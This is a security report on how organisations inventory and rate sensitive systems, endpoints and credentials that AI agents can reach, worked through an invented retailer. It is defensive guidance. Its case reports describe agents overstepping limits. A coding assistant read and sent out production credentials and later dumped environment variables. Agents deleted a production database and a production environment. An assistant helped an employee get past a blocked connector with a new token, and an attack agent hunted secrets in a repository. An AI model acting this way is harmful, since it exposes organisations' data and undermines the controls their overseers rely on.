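# How organisations determine which internal assets are sensitive when AI agents can reach them

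## What a sensitive asset is, and what changes when agents can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, handle invoices and investigate technical faults, and the agents need access to internal systems to do this work. In this report, an asset is any system, data store, endpoint (a network address at which a system accepts requests) or credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system) that an organisation runs or holds. An asset is sensitive if its disclosure, alteration, loss or misuse would seriously harm the organisation or others.

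Identifying sensitive assets is an old task in computer security, and agents have made it more pressing. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber-security agencies from five countries recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never grant them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. An organisation can follow that advice only if it knows which of its data is sensitive and which of its systems are critical.

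### One request, from the agent to the database

The example from here on is an invented online retailer that runs two agents. The coding agent fixes bugs and writes new code for the company's software. The support agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and drafts replies. Together they carry out 2,000 tasks a day. The company has no complete list of its internal systems. All figures about it are invented for illustration.

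A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the support agent needs to see the order. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it cannot open the database by itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something. The call contains a tool name ("look up order") and arguments (the order number). It goes to a tool-call gate, which allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person's approval. If the gate allows it, the tool sends a request to the order database's endpoint and presents a credential. The database then separately checks what that credential permits, which might include reading orders but not stored payment details. The database returns the order, the model reads it, and the agent continues.

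The gate is a request-layer control, which checks an agent's request before it reaches the system. The limit inside the database is a resource-side control, which the system or data store enforces itself, whoever sends the request. Suppose the coding agent finds the same database credential in an old script and connects to the endpoint from a command line. If the gate checks only named tools, it will miss this connection because the agent never makes a "look up order" call, but the database will still block access to payment details.

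OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, explains that a company can compare a proposed action with the task at the boundary between agent and tool, and enforce hard limits at the boundary of the resource. OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A company can also run a gate in log-only mode, which records what the gate would have decided but blocks nothing. How much a company can learn from these records about which assets matter is a separate question.

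### Harm makes an asset sensitive, whatever its type

An asset's type, such as customer database, payroll or settings file, is a poor guide to the harm its exposure could cause. A credential is as sensitive as whatever it gives access to, and so is any file that contains one. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a quality-assurance engineer who asked an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in an ordinary configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for an internal human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside AI service. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose own product observed the sessions.

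An asset can be sensitive because it is costly to replace, even if it isn't secret for long. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the finished edit of a Swedish reality series was deleted weeks before broadcast, which delayed the season from November to some time in 2027. The edit would have been public once it aired, but remaking it was costly. Unnamed sources told a Swedish newspaper that an agent deleted it, while the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup without ruling AI out, but the edit was equally sensitive whatever the cause.

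An asset's type can also make it look more sensitive than it is. A test database of made-up customers may have the same columns as the real one, but its theft would harm nobody. Organisations therefore have to start from consequences when they judge sensitivity, and consider each kind separately, because altering a public price list may do serious harm even though the list needs no secrecy.

### What an agent may do, what it can do, and what would matter

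People often confuse three questions: what the organisation has authorised an agent to do, what the agent can do, and which actions would matter if it took them.

OpenAI's invoice example shows the difference between the first two. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so it can keep working. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every component lets the payment through, even though the organisation never authorised the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI says that an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and that conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules, but the agent may infer that renewal serves the task and go ahead.

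An agent can also do more than its list of permissions shows. Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, asked a mailing list of security specialists how "permission" differs from "authority", and Alan Karp replied with an example. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but a visitor who requests the page sees everything in the file because the server reads it for them. Anyone who looked only at permissions would think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp calls the visitor's indirect power "authority", which is the standard term in his field, but in OpenAI's guide an agent's authority is what the organisation has granted it. To avoid confusion, this report uses *reach* to mean everything an agent can read, change or trigger, directly or through other systems and credentials.

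In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined several coding-agent systems under different permission settings and found that the settings did not closely match the effects the agents could produce. Restricting one tool may change how an agent achieves a result without preventing it from doing so.

An agent's past behaviour also doesn't show everything it can reach. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an agent that helps with technical emergencies at Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer. It could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. In November 2025 his team moved it to a newer model without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the root cause, saw that no human was present yet, and messaged another agent that could write code, asking it for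 a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm followed. The older model could have reached the codebase the same way but never had, so an organisation that judged the agent's reach by watching what it did would have missed this route.

For the example company's support agent, the three questions come apart like this (the answers are invented):

| Action | May it? | Can it? | Would it matter? |
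|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order in the case at hand | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Read every customer's orders | No | Yes, the credential covers them all | Yes, as a mass disclosure |
| Edit the staff lunch menu | No | Yes, the wiki is open to all accounts | Hardly |
| Issue a refund through an old endpoint | No | Nobody has checked | Yes, as a loss of money |

The lunch menu and the customer records would both be marked "no" in a list of forbidden actions. Only the last column shows where the company should spend its effort, and the "can" column shows whether that effort is urgent.

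### What agents change

Agents create a new problem because they don't behave like staff. Much of what keeps people away from dangerous systems isn't written in any access rule. They may not know the system exists, a colleague may have warned them about it, or they may feel uneasy and ask first.

tianpan.co's *Security by Obscurity and the Agent Reading Your Wiki* (2026) works through an imagined case. An endpoint that can reissue refunds has run since 2016. Any internal service can create the token it demands, because its designers assumed that nobody outside the team would ever find the address. Then someone connects an agent to the engineering wiki, and a junior engineer asks it how refunds work. The agent pieces together an old architecture diagram, a chat export and a half-written incident report, and answers with the endpoint, the type of token and a sample request. Obscurity had worked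 as a cost, weeks of searching for an attacker, and that cost has dropped to one question.

There is some anecdotal, first-hand evidence that this happens. In *To the Agents This place is not a place of honor* (benjamincongdon.me, 2026), a platform engineer reports an audit that found code using private APIs well outside their intended purpose. AI had generated much of that code, though he concedes this proves little because AI now generates most code. His stronger evidence is that he has recently seen agents discover internal jobs that modify production systems and convince staff to run them.

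Agents also lack the hesitation that serves as a safeguard when people have access. Paul Cragg, a security firm's technology chief, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent does not reliably understand boundaries a human employee would take for granted. An agent may well heed a written warning, but somebody has to know about the danger and write it down, and the rules that protect old systems are often unwritten.

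Agents are also fast. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported on a coding agent that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds, which is too little time for a colleague to object. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider, but the two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little.

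Employees who change jobs within a company often keep access to systems from their old jobs but never think of using it. An agent that runs under such an employee's account has all of that access. A healthcare governance specialist in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes how access can then spread to other people. Someone cleared to see health records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no clearance, and the colleague can now get the records through the agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that use company-wide credentials. A user with no access to a code repository can get its contents by asking the agent, without exploiting a software flaw. Some companies give one agent the combined permissions of all its users, and tianpan.co observes that no single person there ever held all of those permissions.

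@IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade article, gives an example from Amazon Web Services. An engineer there wanted an agent to fix a minor bug in a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. The agent, which had operator-level permissions, chose to delete the production environment and rebuild it from scratch, and the tool went down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. A human with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but few would have done so to fix a minor bug.

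The weaknesses in all these cases existed before the agent did, but agents can make them riskier. A permission that sat idle for ten years was a small risk because of the person who held it, and an agent does not inherit that person's reasons for leaving it alone. In TechRadar's *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, a Mimecast executive who sells security products argues that an agent runs on an employee's access rights, so the same agent carries different risks in different people's hands, and that companies have called this insider risk for years. He is right about where the permissions come from, but he underrates how much of the old safety came from people not using them.

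The usual remedy is to stop giving agents a human's access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that interim advice published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 20 August 2026 calls for tightly controlled access. According to DIGIT, the advice says each agent should have an identity distinct from any human user's and only the permissions its task requires. This limits what an agent can reach, but a company still has to determine which of the remaining permissions could do serious harm.

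### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for that purpose. An agent's *reachable surface*, or reach, is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its *effective blast radius*, or blast radius for short, is the harm it could still do even when the enforced controls work. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision.

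The guide's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. If the company requires independent approval before any message goes out, the agent can no longer send one by itself. But it can still read the records, and the approval doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path. The retailer's support agent, for example, might copy a customer's details into a delivery note that an outside courier's system picks up automatically. OpenAI concludes that a company has to limit both what the agent reads and what it can send, and should concentrate on effects that an agent can complete without meeting another decision point.

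Clinton sizes blast radius more roughly, as scope (one file or the whole organisation) times severity (an annoyance or a true incident). Neither guide gives units, and it is hard to see how either could. Someone who knows the asset has to judge the severity, so someone has to know the asset exists.

The example company has no asset register, which is a maintained record of assets, their ratings, their owners and the agents that can reach them. It could fill in an entry for the order database today, including the asset owner, the named person or team that decides who may use an asset and answers for its rating. It could not name an owner for the old refund endpoint, because the team that built it broke up years ago. The endpoint still works, so it is an orphaned asset, meaning one that functions but has no current owner. If one task in 10,000 led an agent to the endpoint, that would happen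 about once every five days at 2,000 tasks a day, yet the company's own estimate of the blast radius would leave the endpoint out.

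## Finding the systems, endpoints and credentials an agent can reach

The retailer left the old refund endpoint out of its estimate because nobody there remembered it. Forgotten systems usually leave traces, such as a line in a cloud bill or an address in an old script, but different departments keep these records for other purposes. To find out what its agents can reach, a company has to collect the records, compare them and work out how the systems in them connect.

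Much of the official guidance on inventories predates AI agents. *Asset management*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2021, defines an asset as anything that can produce value for an organisation. It focuses mainly on things a security team has to configure, such as servers, and things an incident could damage, such as customer data. It also includes cloud resources, domain names and digital certificates, so a company that follows the guidance already lists much more than its own hardware.

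The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, gives more exact instructions for a narrower range of things. Under its first control, a company records each device's network address, machine name, owner, department and whether anyone approved its connection, and reviews the list at least every six months. A device list won't show a refund endpoint, because one server can run dozens of endpoints, and it won't show passwords either. CIS has since published guides that extend its controls to AI. The *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) covers MCP, an open standard through which AI systems find and call outside tools. Astrix Security, a vendor that helped write the guides, advises companies to begin with an inventory of models, agents, credentials and the MCP software at both ends of each connection.

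The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes the widest list of what to inventory. According to Farmer and Abutouq's law-firm summary of NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), companies should list models, agents, programming interfaces and their keys, datasets, and the AI features built into other software, with their permissions. Companies should also map how data flows between all of these. NIST warned in the draft that the profile might change significantly, and in May NIST (2026) was still analysing more than 1,400 comments.

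### Starting from the business or from the machines

A company can start its search with its activities or with the systems it runs. If it starts with activities, staff name the ones that can't stop for long. For the retailer these are taking orders, charging cards, sending parcels, paying refunds and paying staff. The security team then asks which systems each activity needs, and which systems those need in turn. Every system is therefore tied to a consequence as soon as it is listed. NIST's draft supports this approach. For organisations securing their AI systems, it gives top priority to identifying the business outcomes that depend on those systems.

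If the company starts with the systems it runs, it can export existing lists from its cloud accounts and network tools. This may take an afternoon and produce hundreds of entries, including systems nobody would have thought to mention. But a name like "db-prod-7" doesn't show whether the machine holds the payroll or a forgotten copy of test data.

Working downward from critical processes identifies important systems but can miss the unimportant ones through which an agent can reach them. No critical process at the retailer depends on the staff wiki, so nobody would name it in an interview about critical processes. Yet an agent can read the wiki, and a page there may contain the address of a critical system and the password for it, much as in tianpan.co's imagined refund case. Technical records contain many of these routes but don't show which systems matter to the business.

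Most companies will need both interviews and technical records. It makes sense to hold the interviews first, because they take little effort and help the team decide which of several hundred entries to examine early. The team can then check what people said against the technical records.

### Where to look, and what each source misses

The interviews work best when the security team asks people about the last time a process broke. People explaining how a process works tend to give the official version, but when they describe a breakdown they mention the spreadsheet, the shared password and the script a colleague runs by hand. The NCSC also points to engineers, who know most about the systems they build and maintain, and to their architecture diagrams, which show what kinds of assets to expect.

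Interviews miss anything the participants don't know about or have forgotten. The retailer's customer-service manager describes the current refund system accurately but doesn't mention the old endpoint, because she has never heard of it. People may also keep quiet about *shadow IT*, the technology that staff use for work outside the company's official records and processes.

The next source is the configuration management database, in which an IT department records the hardware and software it manages. The NCSC recommends that each entry include a confidence score or the date a tool last detected the asset, to help staff tell working servers from scrapped ones. The database misses anything that nobody registered. The device-management tools that supply much of its content may cover only general-purpose computers and skip older equipment. Purchase records fill some of these gaps, but they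 don't show the free cloud services that employees sign up for. The retailer's database lists the server behind the refund endpoint as "legacy-04" but doesn't record what the server does.

Cloud accounts give a more current record, because the provider lists every machine, database and storage area the customer has created there. CIS warns that virtual machines are hard to track when they are paused or shut down. A paused machine is still worth listing, since its disk may hold data and working credentials for other systems.

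The company should collect the records of its identity provider, the service that signs people and programs in to other systems, at the same time. Besides staff accounts, these records cover software accounts (which Microsoft calls service principals) and OAuth grants, through which an employee lets one application act on their behalf in another. An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that deployed agents act through these accounts and grants. He adds that when a company's agents run on a vendor's computers, the vendor has the step-by-step record of what they did, but the customer keeps the audit logs of its own identity provider, cloud and data platforms.

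Identity records have two large gaps. Old systems often keep their own passwords and never contact the identity provider, and an agent may not be recorded as an agent. Dominik Angerer, who runs the software company Storyblok, says in IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential* that most people he knows log the agent in as themselves. The log then contains only the employee's name. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the same problem with shared and borrowed credentials, and reports that NIST's solution, in its October 2026 principles, is to give each agent its own accountable identity. Until a company does this, its security team has to ask employees which agents run under their accounts.

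Network records can reveal systems missing from official lists. A DNS server translates names into network addresses, and its log records which machine looked up which name. The NCSC calls this a passive source because it picks up the side effects of activity without contacting the asset. An active source, such as a network scan, sends requests to machines and collects more detail about each one, but it may miss new assets and can destabilise industrial equipment. CIS recommends running active discovery every day and reviewing passive results every week.

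A log won't show a system that had no traffic while it was being recorded, so a week of records can miss a program that runs once a quarter. DNS logs also miss programs that connect directly to an IP address. Even a complete log usually identifies only the machine contacted, because encryption hides the rest of the request. The retailer can see that something contacted legacy-04, but not whether it requested a harmless status page or a refund.

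For that level of detail the team needs the API catalogue, a list of the endpoints through which the company's programs call each other and the requests each endpoint accepts. A good catalogue provides the detail missing from network logs. But developers write the entries, usually when they publish something they want others to use. An endpoint may never have had an entry if it is older than the catalogue or if a team built it for its own use, and both are true of the refund endpoint.

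Source code often shows how these systems connect. A search for internal addresses reveals which programs call which endpoints, including endpoints missing from the catalogue. The team can run a secret scanner over the same files to look for credentials. Scanners mostly recognise credentials by their format, such as a provider's fixed prefix or a long random string, so they can miss ordinary passwords. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes an example that the security vendor Apiiro reported in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When developers told it to run a command and not ask again, it saved the whole command in a settings file, including any password. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, though only about 2% of the repositories with such a file contained one, and private company code may differ. Apiiro also says that two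 popular scanners miss most passwords of this kind, so a clean scan doesn't prove that the code contains no credentials.

Scanning only the current version of the code can also miss credentials that an agent could find in older versions. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, keeps old versions of every file. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, a vendor of secret-detection tools. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, placing them in configuration files, in the history of changes and on side branches, which are parallel versions of the code. They then had an attack agent search the repository without a secret scanner. In every run in which the agent investigated at all, it found eight of the nine using search commands that developers use daily. One was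 a cloud key that the researchers had deleted in the next change. Some of the prompts never mentioned credentials, but the agent still started looking for them within seconds. The model then declined to use what it had found, so the test is evidence about discovery only.

The retailer scans its code and finds the order-database password in an old script. It finds the refund endpoint only when it also scans the wiki, where a page from the old refund team lists the endpoint's address and a token that still works.

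The last source is the company's list of agents and the tools connected to them. OpenAI recommends an inventory of every pilot and production agent, with its owner, purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. The company should also record the expected effect of each tool. An update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, so the company should keep the new action blocked until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

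Who runs the agent affects how complete this list can be. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* distinguishes agents that run on the provider's systems, on the company's systems, or locally, because where an agent runs determines who controls its logs and tool interfaces. An agent that a developer installed on her own laptop may not appear on any list.

A deeper problem with tool lists is that agents can work without the listed tools. NordLayer, the vendor behind the configuration-file case, observed an employee who wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from the company's documentation platform. The official MCP connection appeared to block this. According to TechRadar, the employee asked whether a newly created API token might offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. A list of connectors would have missed the assistant's access to those pages. Logs from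 a tool-call gate can add to the list, but only for calls that pass through the gate.

### Working out what each credential opens

A team can tell little from a credential string alone about the damage it could do. For each credential it finds, the team has to establish what the credential opens, how much it permits there, when it stops working and which agents can read it.

The inventory should record each credential's location and an identifier, but not the secret value. If it contained working passwords, it would be among the company's most sensitive files. Even without them, a full inventory of systems and their weak points would help an attacker. The NCSC advises companies to let staff look up the assets they are responsible for while preventing bulk queries. The same restriction should apply to agents, which could otherwise retrieve the whole inventory.

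To find out what a credential opens, the team identifies the system that issued it and reads that system's records. Testing the credential is riskier, because testing a refund token might issue a refund. OpenAI suggests asking which services would be harmed if someone stole or misused a given token. The answer should be a list of systems, because staff reuse passwords and one login may work in several places.

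A credential's scope is the set of operations and records it covers. The team has to check this in the database settings rather than the tool's description. The retailer's "look up order" tool fetches one order at a time, which makes the password behind it seem to give less access than it does.

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a specific task and resource. It also cautions that stopping an agent's task may not cancel a token that another service has already received. The inventory should therefore record how to revoke each credential as well as when it expires. Deleting a credential from a file does not revoke it. The key that GitGuardian's researchers removed from the simulated code could still be found in an earlier version.

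The hardest item to fill in is which agents can read the credential. Companies tend to record which agent they gave it to, but an agent can also read credentials it was not given, as the NordLayer case shows. The assistant needed only the token for GitLab, a platform where developers store and review code, but it also read the other credentials in the configuration file. Later, when it worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked this file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs can read and in which developers often keep passwords. This exposed more credentials. The assistant then acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

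NordLayer doesn't identify the customer, and there's no independent confirmation of its account. The case also can't show how often this happens. But the mechanism is ordinary, and a company can check for it without relying on NordLayer's account. An assistant that can open a file can read every credential in it, so an inventory that matched each credential only to its intended user would have missed the coding assistant's access to the human-resources token.

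For this reason the team should work from places to credentials. It lists the files, environment variables, wikis and chat archives that each agent can open, and then marks every credential in them as readable by that agent. Apiiro's findings add some places that are easy to forget, including the agents' own memory files, chat transcripts and handoff notes. The retailer's first entries might look like this (all invented):

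| Credential | Opens | Scope | Expires | Agents that can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Code repository | Read code, propose changes | After one hour | Coding agent |
| Order-database password | Order database | Read all orders, but no stored payment details | Never | Support agent; coding agent, in an old script |
| Refund token | Old refund endpoint | Issue refunds, limit unknown | Never | Both agents, on a wiki page |

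People who can talk to an agent may also gain access to its credentials. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of assessments by an internal NVIDIA team that simulates attacks. The team found several agents that held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. The testers could misuse the credentials through the agent, and often they could also extract them and use them elsewhere. A complete list entry for an agent would therefore include the people who can give it instructions.

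### Reach as a graph

Once the company has these entries, it can treat them as a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows, and calculate an agent's reach. The nodes are identities (a person's account, a program's account or an agent), credentials and systems. An arrow runs from one node to another if whoever controls or can read the first can use the second. An agent's reach is every node it can get to by following arrows. For example, the coding agent can reach the refund endpoint because it can use the wiki, anyone who can read the wiki can use the refund token on it, and anyone with the token can use the endpoint.

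The calculation goes in rounds. Let R₀ contain only the agent, with the credentials that the company issued to it. Each new set, Rₖ₊₁, contains everything in Rₖ plus every node to which an arrow leads from a node in Rₖ. The calculation ends when a round adds nothing. For the retailer's coding agent, three steps are enough:

| Step | New nodes | How the agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code repository, wiki | With its own credentials |
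| 2 | Order-database password, refund token | From an old script in the repository; from a wiki page |
| 3 | Order database, refund endpoint | With the credentials from step 2 |
| 4 | None | The calculation ends |

The agent's permissions list only two systems, the repository and the wiki, but it can reach four systems and two additional credentials. The graph also shows where the company can cut off access. Revoking the refund token puts the endpoint out of the agent's reach, unless another path leads there. Deleting the token from the wiki page may not be enough, because the page's earlier versions may still contain it.

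Real intrusions follow paths of this kind. Help Net Security recounts a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub and found a secret belonging to a company's application. The agent used the secret to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud service where companies store passwords and keys. The attack started outside the company, but an internal agent could follow the rest of the path too. Credential stores deserve attention early in the mapping because access to one vault can lead to every system whose keys it holds.

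Some arrows need several conditions at once. To use the refund endpoint, an agent needs the token, a network connection to the server and a tool that can send the request. The coding agent has a command line and meets all three conditions. The support agent can read the token on the same wiki page, but if its tools only look up orders, edit the wiki and draft messages, it can't send the request and the path stops at the last step. Nobody had checked whether the support agent could issue a refund through the old endpoint, and in this case it couldn't.

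The answer changes if the support agent can file bug reports that the coding agent picks up. The support agent could then ask the coding agent to send the request, much as the agent at Anthropic in Clinton's account asked another agent for a fix. The graph therefore has to include other agents as nodes, with an arrow wherever one can give work to another. The arrow should stay even though the coding agent might refuse, because the company does not enforce that refusal.

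An agent's access also changes when a token expires, an employee changes teams or a connector gains a new action. In NordLayer's documentation case, the path didn't exist until the employee created an API token. To know what an agent could reach next week, and not only today, a company has to treat the ability to create credentials as access to everything those credentials could open.

The team also can't rely on a settings page for every arrow, because Chen and colleagues found that coding agents' permission settings were a poor guide to the effects the agents could produce. The team can mark arrows as confirmed or possible, and test the possible ones in a safe copy of the system when the destination is important. One failed request is weak evidence that an arrow doesn't exist. In the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed, a batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used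 the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent had corrected the version, and its requests for the same secrets succeeded.

When the team is unsure whether to draw an arrow, it's better to draw it, because a false arrow takes some time to investigate but a missing one can hide a whole branch of the graph. If the team draws every arrow it can imagine, though, the graph will show every agent reaching everything and won't help anyone decide what to fix. Recording a reason for each arrow, such as the file that contains the token, limits this. The company can later pass sensitivity ratings along the same arrows.

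### Estimating how much is still missing

A graph can only contain nodes that somebody has found. A company cannot count its unknown systems directly, but it can estimate their number by comparing two lists of systems that it compiled separately. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 80% of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably took about 80% of all the fish in the lake, so dividing the size of the first catch by 0.8 gives an estimate of the total.

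Suppose the retailer has a list of 400 systems from its cloud and identity records and a list of 300 from its network logs, and 240 systems are on both (the figures are invented). The known systems number 400 + 300 − 240 = 460, because adding the lists counts the shared systems twice. Of the 300 systems in the network logs, 240 are also in the cloud and identity records, which is 80%. If those records contain 80% of all systems as well, then their 400 entries are 80% of the total. Writing n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists, m for the overlap and N for the estimated total:

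N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

About 40 systems are therefore on neither list.

Companies that follow CIS may already calculate the fraction that capture-recapture needs. CIS scores an inventory's accuracy as the share of detected devices that also appear in the inventory. With the cloud and identity list as its inventory, the retailer would score 240 / 300, or 80%. CIS uses the score to judge the inventory against what the company has detected. Capture-recapture also applies the percentage to systems that nobody has detected, which requires an additional assumption.

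The estimate depends on the lists being independent, meaning that being on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If they are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the retailer's total is the estimate plus or minus about 18 systems. But the lists are probably not independent, and the resulting error can be much larger.

Suppose the retailer also has 100 old warehouse machines that neither list could include, because they don't use its cloud accounts or central sign-in and their part of the network keeps no logs. The true total is then 600, but the lists still contain 400 and 300 systems and share 240, so the formula still gives 500. The retailer would believe it was missing 40 systems when it was missing 140.

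The estimate is too low because the two lists overlap more than independent lists would. With 600 systems, independent lists of 400 and 300 would share about 400 × 300 / 600 = 200. The actual lists share 240 because both draw on the same 500 visible systems. The formula divides by the overlap, so a larger overlap produces a smaller total. Milder forms of the problem also lower the estimate. Large, busy, well-run systems tend to appear in every record and small, neglected ones in none, so the estimate is most likely to leave out the systems that the company most needs to find.

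CIS advises companies to connect their discovery tools to the inventory so that new devices enter it automatically. This improves the inventory, but it can create this problem too, because the inventory becomes partly a copy of the scan results and the two match almost perfectly. The estimate would then be that hardly anything was missing. A company that wants an estimate has to save the separate lists before it merges them.

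Other mistakes raise the estimate. If 40 of the shared systems have different names on the two lists and nobody matches them, the apparent overlap falls to 200 and the estimate rises to 600. Lists that cover different parts of the company by design, such as one for the cloud and one for the offices, share few systems, so they produce estimates that are far too high. Stale entries also raise the estimate, because a scrapped server can stay in the cloud and identity list for years but can't appear in this month's network log. The team should therefore remove dead entries, match names and use the same period for both lists before calculating the estimate. It should also make separate estimates for systems, endpoints and credentials, since a method that finds most servers may find few passwords.

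The NCSC suggests asking whether the company would notice if someone connected a new laptop to its network, and having penetration testers look for such gaps. The security team can go further by planting harmless dummy systems and credentials and counting how many the search finds, as GitGuardian did with its nine credentials. The result doesn't depend on two lists being independent, but it does depend on where the team hides the dummies, and the team can't hide any in places it has forgotten.

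The retailer can also test its estimate with a third list. If 500 is right, the 460 known systems are 92% of the total, so about 92 of the 100 systems on a new list should already be known. If only 80 are, the same formula gives 460 × 100 / 80 = 575, and the first estimate was too low. The new list has to cover places the earlier ones couldn't. Another export from the cloud account would appear to support the wrong estimate, but someone who walked through the warehouse and listed what was plugged in would find the hundred old machines.

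## Rating how sensitive each asset is

The retailer now has a list of 460 known systems and a graph of what its agents can reach. It can't guard all 460 systems equally, so it has to decide which would cause the most harm if an agent read, changed or broke them. Public bodies and large companies made such decisions long before AI agents existed, and the retailer can borrow their methods, though it will have to add some criteria of its own.

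### Three levels and the high-water mark

US federal agencies rate their unclassified systems using NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. An agency rates the potential impact of three kinds of loss as low, moderate or high. Information loses confidentiality when someone sees it who shouldn't; integrity when someone alters or destroys it without permission; and availability when people can't get at it. According to Route Fifty's *NIST completes new security standard* (2003), low means a limited effect on the agency's mission, its finances or individuals, moderate means a serious effect, and high means a severe or catastrophic one. Since a sensitive asset is one that could do serious harm, any asset rated moderate or high is sensitive, and those rated high are the ones to deal with first.

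The method's main strength is that it rates the three losses separately. The retailer's public price list, for example, gets a low rating for confidentiality and a higher one for integrity. However, the levels have no fixed amounts. Clayton State University's guide to the standard says each organisation has to apply the definitions in its own context. A £50,000 loss might be limited for a supermarket chain and catastrophic for a corner shop. The retailer should therefore write down its own thresholds before it rates anything. Otherwise, two colleagues who agree on the facts about a system can still rate it differently. The retailer might define "severe" as losing a week's revenue or exposing 10,000 customers' records.

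Most systems hold several types of information, and FIPS 199 combines their ratings with a rule called the high-water mark. For each of the three kinds of loss, the system takes the highest rating of any information on it. According to Knox Systems, a vendor, the highest of the three results then becomes the system's overall category, so one high rating makes the whole system high. The rule uses the maximum because someone who breaks into a system can usually reach everything on it. An average would make a database with nine harmless tables and one table of medical notes look nearly harmless.

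When a system's overall rating is the highest of its individual ratings, adding more information can raise it but never lower it. As an invented example, suppose that each type of information independently has a 10% chance of a high rating for each of three kinds of loss. A system with one type of information has three ratings, and the chance that at least one is high is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A system with eight types has 24 ratings, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%. Real ratings often cluster, which lowers the figure, but large shared systems still tend to be rated high. If a company rates 400 of its 460 systems high, the ratings give it very little help in deciding where to start.

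*RA-2 Security Categorization*, in NIST's catalogue of security controls, lets organisations divide the three levels further if they want finer distinctions. This only helps if the team can explain what puts a system in the upper part of "high" rather than the lower. Keeping the three separate ratings next to the overall one takes less work, and an engineer who sees "high for availability only" knows that the system needs a spare more than it needs secrecy.

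### Starting from what the business has to do

Other methods start from the organisation's goals. Business impact analysis comes from planning for fires, floods and power cuts. An analyst asks the manager of each process what would happen if it stopped for an hour, a day or a week, then works out how long an outage and how much loss of recent data the company could tolerate. The retailer loses money as soon as it can't charge cards, but it could do without its payroll system for a fortnight after payday. Managers can answer these questions without knowing about computers, and they give their answers in hours and money.

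Business impact analysis mostly covers what happens when a process stops, but an agent can leak or quietly alter data without stopping anything. A payroll system that the company can do without for two weeks still holds every employee's salary and bank details. The analyst has to ask separately what would happen if the process kept running with wrong data, or if a stranger could read the data.

Criticality analysis extends the approach to the parts inside a system. NIST (2018) explained that some earlier guidance on setting priorities ranked projects by the organisation's goals, while other guidance ranked components by their function within a system, so an organisation could fail to see that a component mattered to its goals. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018) sets out a method that connects these levels. It ranks programmes, systems and components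 by "their importance to the goals of an organization" and by the impact of their loss or poor performance (definition quoted in Myerson, *How criticality analysis benefits from an entropy engineer*). At the retailer, the analysis would trace the goal of getting paid to the checkout system, and from there to a small program that reads the bank's replies. If that program treated every reply as an approval, the company would ship goods that nobody had paid for. A ranking of whole systems would not include that program. However, analysing components takes a lot of work, and few companies could do it for every system they run.

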